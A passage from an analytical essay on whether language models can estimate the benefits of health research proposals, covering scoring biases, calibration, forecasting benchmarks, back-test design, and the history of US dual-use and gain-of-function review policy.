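The evidence on country alone is weaker. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) cites a study in which articles by authors from large Western countries tended to score higher, by amounts that varied by field. The study did not swap the countries, so real differences between the articles may explain some of this. For comparison, *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) grouped judges and papers into Global North and Global South and found that region explained only about 0.1% of the variation in ratings, while differences between individual judges explained about 26%.

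*Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* also describes a comparison of ChatGPT-4o mini's scores with departments' average expert scores in clinical medicine. The model gave relatively higher scores to theoretical biology, such as genetics, than to studies of patients, possibly because originality is explicit in basic biology, while clinical research can be conservative and focus on reliability and benefits to society. A screener who used such scores to compare a genetics project with a patient trial could undervalue the trial for qualities that make it useful.

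Howell and colleagues recommend removing all signs of identity before a model sees the text, because other studies have found that instructing a model to be fair is unreliable. Deleting the names may not be enough, since GPT-4o-mini could identify who really wrote six of the ten papers, apparently from earlier versions in its training data. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts to prevent this. A proposal is less likely to be in the training data, but it usually cites the team's earlier work, which could reveal who they are. The team's skill affects whether an experiment will succeed, but not how many people the disease kills, so a screener could hide the names while the model estimates the value of success and have a person assess the team.

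### When models write the proposals too

Many applicants now use language models to write their proposals. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied about 5,700 confidential submissions from two American universities to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), along with about 131,000 public awards from the same agencies. They estimated AI use from the words in each abstract, combining evidence across many words. For example, if a word appears in 1% of human-written sentences, 11% of machine-written ones and 2% of the sentences in a set of abstracts, about a tenth of the sentences in that set are probably machine-written.

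They also measured how distinctive each abstract was, using its average distance in meaning from everything the same agency had funded the year before. At both agencies, among both submissions and awards, abstracts with more AI use were less distinctive. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use lowered an award's distinctiveness by about 5 percentile points at NSF and 4 at NIH. The analysis compared abstracts by the same researcher, so these results don't simply reflect conventional scientists using more AI.

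The results on funding differed by agency:

- **NIH:** the same increase in AI use went with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. Funded projects produced about 5% more publications, but not significantly more highly cited ones.
- **NSF:** AI use had no significant association with funding or with the number of publications.

The NSF sample had 1,600 submissions, compared with 4,100 at NIH, and may have been too small to show a modest effect. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) reports that the contrast between the agencies also held within biomedical research, so a difference in subject matter does not fully explain it.

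None of this proves that AI makes ideas more conventional. Researchers may use AI more often for routine projects, and standard phrasing could make an abstract look less distinctive even if the idea is unusual. The results also don't show how a model would have judged the proposals. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) reports that, to the researchers' knowledge, both agencies rely on human reviewers. Qian speculates that NIH's reviewers may favour incremental projects that will reliably yield papers, and that AI helps applicants fit that pattern.

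If models also judged the proposals, the two tendencies could reinforce each other. Qian and colleagues found that abstracts with more AI use had more complex writing, a feature that Kousha and Thelwall linked to higher ChatGPT scores. Applicants who used a model would gain an advantage unrelated to their projects, and others would copy them. Once everyone used a model, the advantage would disappear, but every benefit claim would be equally polished, so well-supported claims would be harder to tell from hopeful ones.

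Applicants could also run the judging model themselves and revise until the score rose. In Li and colleagues' simulation, every machine-written paper passed after at most two rounds of revision. Human checkers found that the first revision had helped with 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could address, so some of the improvement was real. The rest were no better, although the average score had gone up.

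Unusual proposals could be underrated the most, even though they may have more counterfactual benefit. Proposals that resemble earlier awards can still be valuable. For example, repeating a vaccine trial in a neglected population may save many lives even if it is unoriginal.

Models can also make new work sound less new than it is. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested models on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. An unclear answer could easily lead a screener to undervalue a proposal. If it suggested that half the benefit of the vaccine-storage test would come without it, when the true share is a tenth, the estimate would fall from 90 years of healthy life to 50. Zyskind raised the share of plain answers from 8% to 95% by building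 each answer from the model's direct judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited. A screener should likewise ask the model whether anyone has already answered the question, separately from any request for a general review.

### A test set for screeners

A screener can check for these faults before relying on a model. The table uses the invented treatment project from the previous section, which has an expected benefit of 2,000 DALYs. Suppose the chance of adoption is 20% because a health service has agreed in principle to use the treatment, and would be 5% without that agreement.

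| Version | What the screener changes | Correct estimate | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated benefits | "Could reduce deaths" becomes "will transform care", with no new evidence | 2,000 (no change) | The estimate rises |
| Benefits removed | The claimed benefits and the health service's agreement disappear | About 500 (a fall of three-quarters) | The estimate barely falls |
| Same content reworded | Another model rewrites the text, and a person checks that the facts and the strength of the claims are the same | 2,000 (no change) | The estimate moves either way |
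| Author names swapped | A little-known university replaces a famous one, with the same skills and equipment | 2,000 (no change) | The estimate falls |
| False disease burden | The proposal claims 3,000,000 DALYs a year instead of 1,000,000 | 2,000, with a warning about the figure | The estimate rises towards 6,000 |

The version without benefits is essential, because a model that gave the same number every time would otherwise pass. The model needs access to official statistics to check the claim in the false-burden version. *Hype or not?* (2025) describes a list of 140 adjectives that can be promotional in biomedical writing, which the screener could use to write the exaggerated version.

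One run of each version is not enough. When Thorne and colleagues' model read whole proposals, its scores for the same text had a variance of 0.80, which is a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on the six-point scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of *d* points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of runs needed for each version is

runs = 2 × variance × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

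This gives about 50 runs for a change of half a point. Section-by-section review had a variance of 0.49 and would need about 31 runs. The screener should spread the runs over several proposals, since a famous name might change a model's estimate for an influenza project but not for a malaria one. Estimates in DALYs can vary by large factors between runs, so the screener should compare their logarithms.

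## Calibrating the estimate

A model that ignores hype and famous names can still give estimates that are too high or too low. Calibration corrects them by comparing past estimates with what happened. The UKRI scores show how large the correction can be.

### Inflated and bunched scores

All six models that Thelwall and colleagues tested gave higher average scores than the reviewers did in all four funding calls, and nearly all spread their scores less widely. In the second EPSRC call, reviewers averaged 4.34 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.87, while Gemma 3 27B averaged 4.73 with a standard deviation of 0.31. The exception was the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, whose scores in the first EPSRC call varied slightly more than the reviewers' (a standard deviation of 0.89 compared with 0.82). It was also the worst of the Gemma models at ranking proposals, so a wide spread doesn't show that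 a model can distinguish stronger proposals from weaker ones.

The inflation differed between calls. Reviewers gave the second ESRC call their lowest average score, while Gemma 3 27B gave it its highest average, a gap of 0.77 points. In the first EPSRC call the gap was only 0.33, so a funder that subtracted that amount from every later score would still have overrated the second ESRC call's applications by 0.44 points on average. The file format may have contributed, because UKRI supplied that ESRC call as plain text and the others as PDFs. Scores also varied with the instructions. In the first ESRC call, Gemma averaged 4.41 with the short version of the criteria and 4.82 with the long one. A correction calculated for one model, prompt and kind of proposal may therefore fail for others.

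### Stretching and shrinking

Thelwall and colleagues mention that a funder could convert a model's scores to the human scale by subtracting and multiplying by correction factors. Choosing these factors in the obvious way, so that the scores' average and spread match the reviewers', gives poor estimates. The rough calculation below, which is not theirs, shows why. It uses their figures for the second EPSRC call and treats their mean rank correlation of 0.26 as an ordinary correlation that holds in this call.

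Take a proposal two standard deviations above Gemma's average, with a score of 5.35. Stretching puts it two standard deviations above the reviewers' average as well, at 4.34 + 2 × 0.87, or 6.08 on a scale that ends at 6. That would be the right prediction only if the model and the reviewers agreed perfectly. Shrinkage allows for their disagreement by multiplying the distance from the average by the correlation:

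corrected score = reviewers' average + correlation × (standard deviations above the model's average) × reviewers' standard deviation

This gives 4.34 + 0.26 × 2 × 0.87, or 4.79.

Before consulting the model, a funder's best guess for any proposal in the call was 4.34, with a standard deviation of 0.87. An exceptionally high score from Gemma raises that guess by 0.45 points and reduces the standard deviation by about 3%, to 0.87 × √(1 − 0.26²), or 0.84. If the scores are roughly normal, there is still a 30% chance that reviewers rated this proposal below average, although it is among Gemma's top 2% or 3%.

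Gemma's scores were bunched together, but they should have been bunched even more closely, because a model that can barely distinguish between proposals should give them all similar scores. With a correlation of 0.26, well-calibrated predictions of the reviewers' scores would have a standard deviation of 0.26 × 0.87, or 0.23, while Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of 0.31.

The same correction applies to estimates in DALYs, preferably on a logarithmic scale because benefits differ by large factors. Suppose a typical successful project of some kind saves 200 DALYs, and a model estimates that a new one would save 100 times as many, or 20,000, if it succeeded. If the model's errors have the same variance as the real benefits on the logarithmic scale, the correction should halve the gap between the two figures on that scale. The corrected estimate is then ten times the typical benefit,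 or 2,000 DALYs. If the errors have three times the variance of the benefits, the correction should keep only a quarter of the gap, which gives about 630 DALYs.

Nobody has measured how large a model's errors are in DALYs, so a screener would have to guess how far to shrink the model's estimates. But using the raw estimates is also a guess, because it assumes the model makes no errors. That assumption is especially bad for the projects with the highest estimates, since the model is most likely to have overrated them and they are the ones whose benefits seem to justify a serious risk.

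### Ways to correct an estimate

Linear recalibration, such as the shrinkage formula above, fits a straight line to past scores and outcomes. This requires estimating the average inflation and the slope, and the slope takes far more data to estimate. With 100 past proposals like those in the EPSRC call, a funder would know the average inflation to within about 0.17 points. But a measured correlation of 0.26 would be compatible with a true one from 0.07 to 0.43, so the funder would barely know how much to shrink the scores. With all 709 applications in the call, the range would narrow to between 0.19 and 0.33.

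Isotonic recalibration drops the assumption of a straight line and requires only that a higher score never leads to a lower prediction. Suppose proposals that a model scored at about 4.4, 4.6, 4.8 and 5.0 had average reviewer scores of 3.9, 4.3, 4.2 and 4.6. The two middle averages are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and, if they are the same size, predicts 4.25 for both. This can correct a model whose scores are informative at the bottom of the scale but not at the top. However, each step in the fitted curve depends mainly on the proposals in that step. Estimating one step's average to within 0.2 points would take about 70 proposals, so ten steps would use the whole EPSRC call. The method also can't predict a benefit larger than the highest average in its past data, which is a drawback when a few huge successes matter most.

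Averaging repeated scores needs no outcome data, but it removes only the random variation between runs. If every run overrates fashionable topics, the average will too. Given the small gain from averaging ten scores instead of five, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that even unlimited runs would raise Gemma's correlation with reviewers only from 0.26 to about 0.3. Averaging also narrows the spread of the scores, so a correction fitted to ten-run averages will be wrong for single scores.

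A screener can also ask for a range instead of a single number, such as one with an 80% chance of containing the true benefit. The screener can then use past cases to check whether the ranges are wide enough. If only half of the outcomes fall inside their ranges, and the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the ranges should be 1.9 times as wide on that scale. A range of 500 to 8,000 DALYs would become about 140 to 28,000. With 100 past cases, the measured share of outcomes inside their ranges would be accurate to about 8 percentage points.

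A single range is useless for a project that will probably achieve nothing. The treatment project from the earlier example has a 98% chance of saving no DALYs, so a correct 80% range runs from zero to zero. The screener should ask separately for the chance of any benefit and for the range of benefits if the project succeeds.

The last method is to combine the model with human reviewers, giving each the weight that past data support. The table extends the UKRI calculation, under the same assumptions, to show how uncertain a funder would remain about the reviewers' consensus.

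| What the funder has | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 |
| The model's score | 0.56 |
| One reviewer's score | 0.53 |
| Three reviewers' scores | 0.43 |
| Three reviewers' scores and the model's | 0.42 |

The model is nearly as informative as one reviewer, but adds little once three people have read the proposal. Reviewers should give their scores before they see the model's. Otherwise their scores may move towards the model's, and the funder would count the model's estimate twice.

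All of the corrections here use reviewers' scores as the reference. The corrected 4.79 is a good guess at the score reviewers would give. Correcting an estimate of health benefits in the same way would require data on health outcomes.

### How well models forecast other events

General forecasting has far more outcome data, and language models have improved at it quickly. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports results from an earlier round of ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.081. The institute's *AI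 models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the claim of parity because the human scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026) also criticizes the claim in *The Copier Line*, pointing out that some of ForecastBench's questions come with a prediction market's current price. Of the entrants with enough settled questions, 442 did worse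 than that price, and none clearly beat it. Grant proposals have no market price, so a model that relied on such prices would lose that help.

Good accuracy also doesn't guarantee good calibration. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight recent models on 287 yes-or-no questions as of 1 July 2026, with search tools that hid anything published later. They measured the expected calibration error by sorting the forecasts into ten groups by probability:

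ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |average forecast in group *b* − share of events in group *b* that happened|

Here *n*_b is the number of forecasts in group *b* and *N* is the total. If the forecasts in a group average 80% but only 70% of the events happen, that group's gap is 0.10. Claude Opus 5.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-6 Astra, but its calibration error was 0.110, compared with 0.058 for Astra. With so few questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an error of roughly 0.05 to 0.06 by chance, so Opus probably had a real calibration problem and Astra may not have.

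The researchers also blocked prediction-market sites, and six of the models with search still came close to the market's accuracy on 54 questions, so copying prices can't explain all of the models' success. But even the best model's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of always answering 50%. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than that constant answer, with or without search.

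The size of a calibration error matters less to a value estimate than where on the probability scale it falls. An error of six percentage points changes the estimate little for a project with a 50% chance of success. But if a project's true chance is 2% and the model gives it 8%, the estimate of its expected benefit is four times too high.

A model's forecasting method can improve its calibration. *LEAP* (2026) found that single-pass forecasts were sharply overconfident when wrong, while a method that combined separate pieces of evidence kept confidence closer to accuracy. But success on news questions may not extend to laboratory science, because Sehwag and colleagues found that models predicting the results of experiments were right about 20% of the time, regardless of their confidence.

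### From months to decades

Most of these questions resolve within months, whereas the health benefits of research can take decades to appear. *LEAP* reports that forecasting becomes harder as the gap between evidence and outcome grows. People have the same difficulty. A 2015 study described by Hindustan Times found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away only as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

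Correcting the forecasts may not solve this. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) describes a system that predicts a patient's next state and builds each later prediction on the one before. Even after the researchers corrected its probabilities using separate data, the calibration error generally grew with the number of steps. Forecasting patients' health is only an analogy, but an estimate of health benefit also depends on a chain of predictions, from laboratory results to a trial to adoption.

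Counterfactual benefit adds a different difficulty, because a screener needs to know what would happen with and without the project, while most forecasting tests cover only whether something will happen. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested "if this, then what" questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Even a correct answer to such a question can mislead. Funded projects may lead to more treatments because funders choose promising topics, not because of the funding itself. The institute is studying this with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

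The lack of feedback is the most basic obstacle. A forecaster whose questions resolve every two months can correct its errors 120 times in 20 years, while one that makes 20-year forecasts can do so only once, when nobody will still be using the model that made them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecaster that, in July 2026, gave a 7% chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Its explanation sensibly covered the biology, the time needed for trials and whether people would use the products. The explanation also included a warning that the US lacks the routine monitoring needed to confirm such a fall, so the forecast may be impossible to score even in 2040. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found similar problems in old long-range forecasts, which were often too vague to mark right or wrong.

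### Designing a back-test

To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers can take a model trained only on old text, have it score proposals from the same period, and compare its scores with later publications, trials, approvals and health records.

Models with suitable training data now exist, but they are small. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that other teams have trained models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Their own model, trained on text up to 1913, has 7.24 billion parameters. It answered 43% of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model, so excluding later text can make a model much less capable. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) describe the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*. If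 one of these models predicted which proposals led to treatments, that would be good evidence that the task is possible.

Models can also learn information from after their training cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues note that a model with a 1930 cutoff correctly named the US president of 1936. Old documents can carry later additions, such as library stamps, and a proposal file might contain an award number showing that the project won funding. Researchers would need to remove these marks before giving the file to the model.

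A back-test of a current model can use only proposals newer than its training data, and so only early outcomes. The model's official cutoff date is not a safe guide to what that data contains. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found signs that GPT-4o had information about events after its stated cutoff, and they regard a model's release date as the safe limit. Search tools can also reveal later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. A back-test should use an archive saved at the time, or one that a separate program has screened for later information.

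Researchers also have to choose the proposals without considering how they turned out. If they took proposals from 2020 and kept only those with a settled outcome, they would include vaccines that reached the market quickly and leave out slow projects that might still succeed. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have become known by the time of the test. To test estimates of benefit over 20 years, researchers would therefore need proposals that are at least 20 years old.

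The test should include rejected proposals wherever a funder will release them, even though the projects may never have happened. Researchers could record whether and when someone else later did the same work. If another group reached the result three years later without the grant, that provides evidence, unavailable from funded projects alone, about how much time the grant would have saved.

Before anyone sees the outcomes, the researchers should fix and publish the model version, the prompt, the number of runs, the predictions and the measures of success. They should fit any correction on older proposals and test it on newer ones. Otherwise they could try many versions and report the luckiest. For example, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. If none had been better than the market, about 26 would still have passed a test with a 5% false-positive rate by chance.

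The model should also have to beat simple alternatives. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares each model with a forecast that ignores each question's content and gives the average rate for its group. For value estimates, the equivalent forecast would be the usual success rate for each disease and type of research. Human reviewers' scores for the same proposals would provide a second comparison.

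### Counting the rare successes

Average scores can hide whether a model recognises the few projects that produce most of the benefit. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites and about 0.5% to each of the rest, and one of the favourites wins. The second forecast is more useful but has worse calibration, because one in five favourites won when the forecast implied one in ten.

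The Brier score has a related fault when success is rare. If 2% of projects succeed, always forecasting 2% scores 0.0196, so perfect forecasts would improve the score by less than 0.02. A back-test should therefore check the large successes separately, for example by measuring how much of the total benefit came from the 10% of proposals the model rated highest.

Checking a model's estimates against outcomes requires very large samples. Suppose that 2% of proposals succeed and that a good model's top tenth succeeds twice as often, at 4%. Researchers would need about 6,400 proposals, about 128 of them successful, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

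Testing the estimated amounts of benefit is harder still. If the benefits of successful projects vary as widely as in the earlier example, where the top tenth of successes produced about half of the benefit, researchers would need about 18,000 proposals to measure the average benefit to within 25%. They need that average to tell whether a model's estimates are too high overall. A test of 1,000 proposals would contain about 20 successes, and one or two of those could determine the result.

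Large databases exist for patents, but not for health outcomes. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (Tao, Thelwall and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' scores for 107,615 biotechnology papers, published between 1980 and 2015, with how often patents had cited each paper. The scores gave some information about later patent use and were better than random selection at finding the papers that patents cited most, but the models' performance differed substantially between fields, journals and countries. Tao, Thelwall and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test forecasting. The models were recent enough to have learned which discoveries became important, and they read finished papers rather than proposals.

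Their sampling method would still help in a back-test. They collected every paper in their search that had patent citations, but only 20,000 of the 463,573 that had none. When calculating correlations, they gave each paper without patent citations a weight of 23.18. About 85% of the papers they collected have patent citations, compared with about 20% of all the papers in their search, so a model calibrated to the sample without these weights would greatly overstate the chance of success. The method lets researchers score thousands fewer failures, but they still have to search the full set to find the successes.

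Patents arrive sooner than health benefits, so they can provide some early feedback on a model's estimates. *Funding the Frontier* (2025) describes a system that learns from past grants to predict whether a recent one will lead to a patent. Researchers could test a language model's estimates in stages, checking its forecasts of patents and early trials first and of approvals later. Accurate early forecasts would give reason to trust the model's estimates for those stages, but its estimates for later stages would still need wide ranges.

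## How dual-use reviews have assessed benefits

Since 2012, US rules have required reviewers to consider the benefits of dual-use research, but the rules cover risks in far more detail. The main official study of gain-of-function research likewise quantified some of the risks but mostly described the benefits in words. Both the rules and the study arose from the dispute over the 2011 bird flu experiments.

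### The benefits claimed for the bird flu experiments

Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had made H5N1 viruses that spread between mammals. Supporters claimed that health agencies could watch wild viruses for the same mutations, and that vaccine makers could prepare earlier for a virus that had acquired them. On 30 December 2011, before either study appeared in a journal, three senior NIH officials defended the research in a *Washington Post* article called "A flu risk worth taking". *The Fauci factor* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) recounts that one of them, Anthony Fauci, repeated in 2012 that he thought the benefits outweighed the risks. His main reason was that a pandemic was more likely to start in nature, so scientists had to stay ahead of the threat.

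A likely pandemic makes good preparation valuable, but it isn't evidence that these experiments would improve preparation. Their benefit depends on how much illness a health agency could prevent by knowing the mutations, and on whether it could have learned enough from safer studies. Wain-Hobson, a critic of such research, objects that nobody had done a risk-benefit analysis before the controversy began.

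In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on dual-use research, recommended that the journals publish the studies without the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. In March 2012, after the researchers had revised their manuscripts, it recommended publication. The health secretary accepted this advice on 20 April, according to the list of official documents in NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*.

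The board was deciding whether to publish finished work, not whether to fund it. The experiments had already created the viruses and the knowledge, so only the extra benefit of sharing the details counted in favour of publication. Someone screening a proposal can still prevent all of the risk, but has to estimate the full benefit of the research before anyone knows the result.

Wain-Hobson argues that the promised benefits never came. He points out that a coronavirus caused the next pandemic, and says that virology has still never predicted one. This is good evidence against any claim that the experiments would reveal which virus was coming next, but weak evidence about whether they would help in an H5N1 pandemic, because there hasn't been one.

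Researchers could test the surveillance claim without waiting for a pandemic. They could list the occasions when a health agency found one of the published mutations in a wild virus, and check whether the agency acted differently as a result, for example by developing a new vaccine strain. They would then have to check whether earlier or safer work had already identified the same mutation. The critics found that no experiment of this kind in the supporters' own table had led to an approved US product. This counts against the vaccine claim, though developers might not have sought approval for a vaccine that nobody has needed yet.

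When President Trump signed an order restricting such research in May 2025, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that the research "does not protect us from pandemics", as the magazine Reason (2025) reported. NIH's leaders have made nearly opposite claims about the same kind of work, and neither claim is an estimate of its benefits. Fauci's doesn't show how much harm the research would prevent, and Bhattacharya's is so broad that one useful result would refute it.

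### What US policies asked of reviewers

The U.S. government issued its first general policy, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research*, on 29 March 2012, while the dispute was still going on. It covered 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. Funding agencies had to "assess the risks and benefits" of any project that met the policy's definition of dual use research of concern. The rest of that instruction concerns only risk, such as whether a method or open access to the results could create danger. Agencies then had to plan safeguards "based on the risk assessment". They had to report the number of projects and summarise the risks and safeguards, but did not have to report any benefits they had found.

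The policy did allow for benefits in one of its seven categories. It covered experiments that disrupt immunity or weaken a vaccine's effect only if they lacked a "clinical or agricultural justification". A project to test whether a vaccine would still work against a changed virus might have been exempt from review because of its purpose. The corresponding categories in the 2024 and 2026 policies don't contain this exception.

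Another policy in 2014 gave universities and other research institutions their own review duties for the same pathogens and experiments. The government's Federal Register notice (2014) describes the aim of the two policies as managing the risks and ensuring that the benefits materialise.

Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014), in *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, criticised this system for relying on scientists to judge misuse. Scientists can say how much damage misuse could do and how hard it would be, but they don't know who wants to misuse the research or what the security services are doing to stop them, because that information is mostly secret. Without it, reviewers may approve work that someone is likely to misuse, or block valuable work that nobody would misuse. But Lev and Samimian-Darash thought scientists could soundly assess both the likelihood and the size of the public-health benefits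 of their research.

They offer no evidence for this, and experts have a poor record of forecasting research results. Specialists correctly answered only about a fifth of the questions about new experiments in their own subfields, and only five of the 101 highly promising laboratory findings from around 1980 had led to a licensed product by 2002. An estimate of public-health value also depends on disease burden, rival projects and the decisions of health services, which a virologist may know little about. But most of that information is public, unlike information about people who plan attacks, so a language model is better placed to estimate a project's benefits than the probability that someone will misuse it.

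In 2017 the government added a framework for research expected to create more dangerous versions of potential pandemic pathogens. Reviewers at the health department had to decide whether the benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer and equally effective method could answer the same question.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined these policies and set the order of review. The funding agency would first complete its ordinary review of scientific merit. If the agency was considering funding the project, the applicant's institution would confirm that the policy applied and write a risk-benefit assessment. The agency would then decide whether "the potential benefits justify the potential risks". Its parent department would also review work on enhanced pandemic pathogens.

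The 2024 policy mentions several kinds of benefit, including new diagnostic tests, treatments, disease surveillance and emergency preparedness, but "benefit" is not among the 14 terms it defines. Its outline of the review process refers readers to a separate guide for examples of how to assess and reduce risks, but mentions no examples of how to assess benefits. The policy also bases the degree of oversight on the risks. This is sensible for deciding how closely to watch a project, but it gives reviewers no reason to examine a large claimed benefit more carefully than a small one.

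On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, a presidential order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work. The deadline passed without a new policy, and one was not issued until July 2026.

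| Policy | Who assesses the benefits | What reviewers have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Funding agencies | What the risks and benefits are, and which safeguards to apply |
| 2014 | Institutions as well as agencies | The same, for the same pathogens and experiments |
| 2017 | Health department reviewers | Whether the benefits justify the risks, and whether a safer method would do |
| 2024 | The institution, with the agency checking its work | Whether the benefits justify the risks |
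| 2026 | The applicant and the institution, with an independent body checking their work | Whether the research falls under a funding ban |

### The Gryphon analysis

The most thorough official attempt to assess benefits came during an earlier pause, which began in October 2014 when the government stopped funding some gain-of-function research and asked NSABB to advise on a policy. NIH gave the consultancy Gryphon Scientific a $1.1 million contract to analyse the risks and benefits, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The study took eight months and covered modified influenza viruses and coronaviruses.

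In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), Gryphon made a quantitative assessment of the risk of accidents, a "semi-quantitative" assessment of deliberate threats, and a separate assessment of benefits. The methods differ partly because of the available evidence. Analysts can break an accident into steps, such as a torn glove, an infected worker and an infection that spreads outside the laboratory, and estimate how often each step leads to the next. They have much less evidence about how often someone will try to misuse research. Estimating benefits involves a longer chain of steps, because a finding has to lead to a product or a policy that health services then adopt.

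Ronald Atlas of the University of Louisville argued that the benefits of fundamental research are impossible to quantify for a risk-benefit analysis because they are often unexpected and slow to appear. He was speaking at a workshop that informed the government's review of gain-of-function research, as the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) reports.

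Reviewers can estimate benefits without naming breakthroughs in advance, which Atlas is right to say nobody can do. The 101 laboratory findings give a rough success rate for similar research, even though nobody could have known in 1980 which ones would succeed. However, most of the value comes from rare successes, and a success rate doesn't help much in predicting how large they will be. The estimate would therefore have a very wide range, but it would still be more informative than a list of possible uses. Atlas's argument is also a problem for defenders of risky research, because they can't show that the benefits exceed a risk that Gryphon did quantify if nobody can quantify those benefits.

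Gryphon presented its results to NSABB's working group in November 2015 and at a public meeting in January 2016. The panel invited to discuss them included Fouchier, whose experiments had helped start the dispute, and Thomas Inglesby of the Center for Health Security, then part of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies*). The working group used the report to understand the risks and potential benefits and to consider alternative approaches, according to the minutes of NSABB's May 2016 meeting (NSABB 2016).

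Wain-Hobson complains that the report was mainly about biological risks and that nobody weighed them against the supposed benefits. This is partly unfair, since assessing benefits was one of the study's three main tasks, but he has a point about the weighing. An estimated number of infections and a description of how research could help vaccine developers have no common unit, so two reviewers who accept every finding in the report must still judge for themselves how much the described benefits are worth, and could reach opposite decisions.

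### Whether a safer method would give the same benefit

Gryphon's most useful step was to compare the benefits of gain-of-function research with those of other approaches. According to the counts Evans cites from that analysis, gain-of-function work was uniquely useful for only a minority of the goals in influenza and coronavirus research. Where another approach could reach the same goal, supporters cannot credit gain-of-function work with the entire benefit.

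Casagrande explains that Gryphon measured the change in risk relative to research on unmodified ("wild type") pathogens, but compared the benefits with those of "alternative research and innovations", which could include work that involves no live virus. Suppose a risky experiment has a risk of 30 years of healthy life lost, a study of the unmodified virus has a risk of 10, and a study of genetic sequences on a computer has almost none. The risky experiment adds 20 years of risk compared with the study of the unmodified virus and about 30 compared with the computer study. If a review compares the experiment's benefits with those of the computer study, it should use the same study to measure the added risk.

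Another weakness of the 2017 test is that reviewers check only whether a safer method is equally effective, not how much less effective it is. Suppose the answer to a question would save 1,000 years of healthy life, and a risky experiment has a 60% chance of finding it, compared with 45% for a safer one. The risky experiment passes the test because the safer one is less effective. But its expected benefit is 600 years and the safer one's is 450, so taking the extra risk adds only 150 years. A reviewer who credits the risky experiment with all 600 overstates the benefit of taking the extra risk fourfold.

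This calculation assumes that the safer experiment is a real option. It usually is when a reviewer can make funding conditional on a change of method, since the same team would do the work with the same money. If the safer method needs equipment or skills the team lacks, it is a separate, competing proposal.

To use a language model for this comparison, a screener should describe both methods and ask how likely each is to answer the research question. The screener should not ask whether the risky method is "necessary", because a yes-or-no answer would hide small differences. The result would still need a wide margin of error because the comparison depends on the difference between the methods. Models that reproduced the total benefits of cancer treatments almost exactly were less accurate about the difference between two treatments.

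### The rule now in force

The US Government's current policy is dated 20 July 2026 and was published on 28 July. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if the work could also seriously harm society. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the ban as covering experiments like those on H5N1. The government justifies the ban by stating that in some clear cases the potential benefits do not outweigh the risks, but the policy cites no analysis of those benefits.

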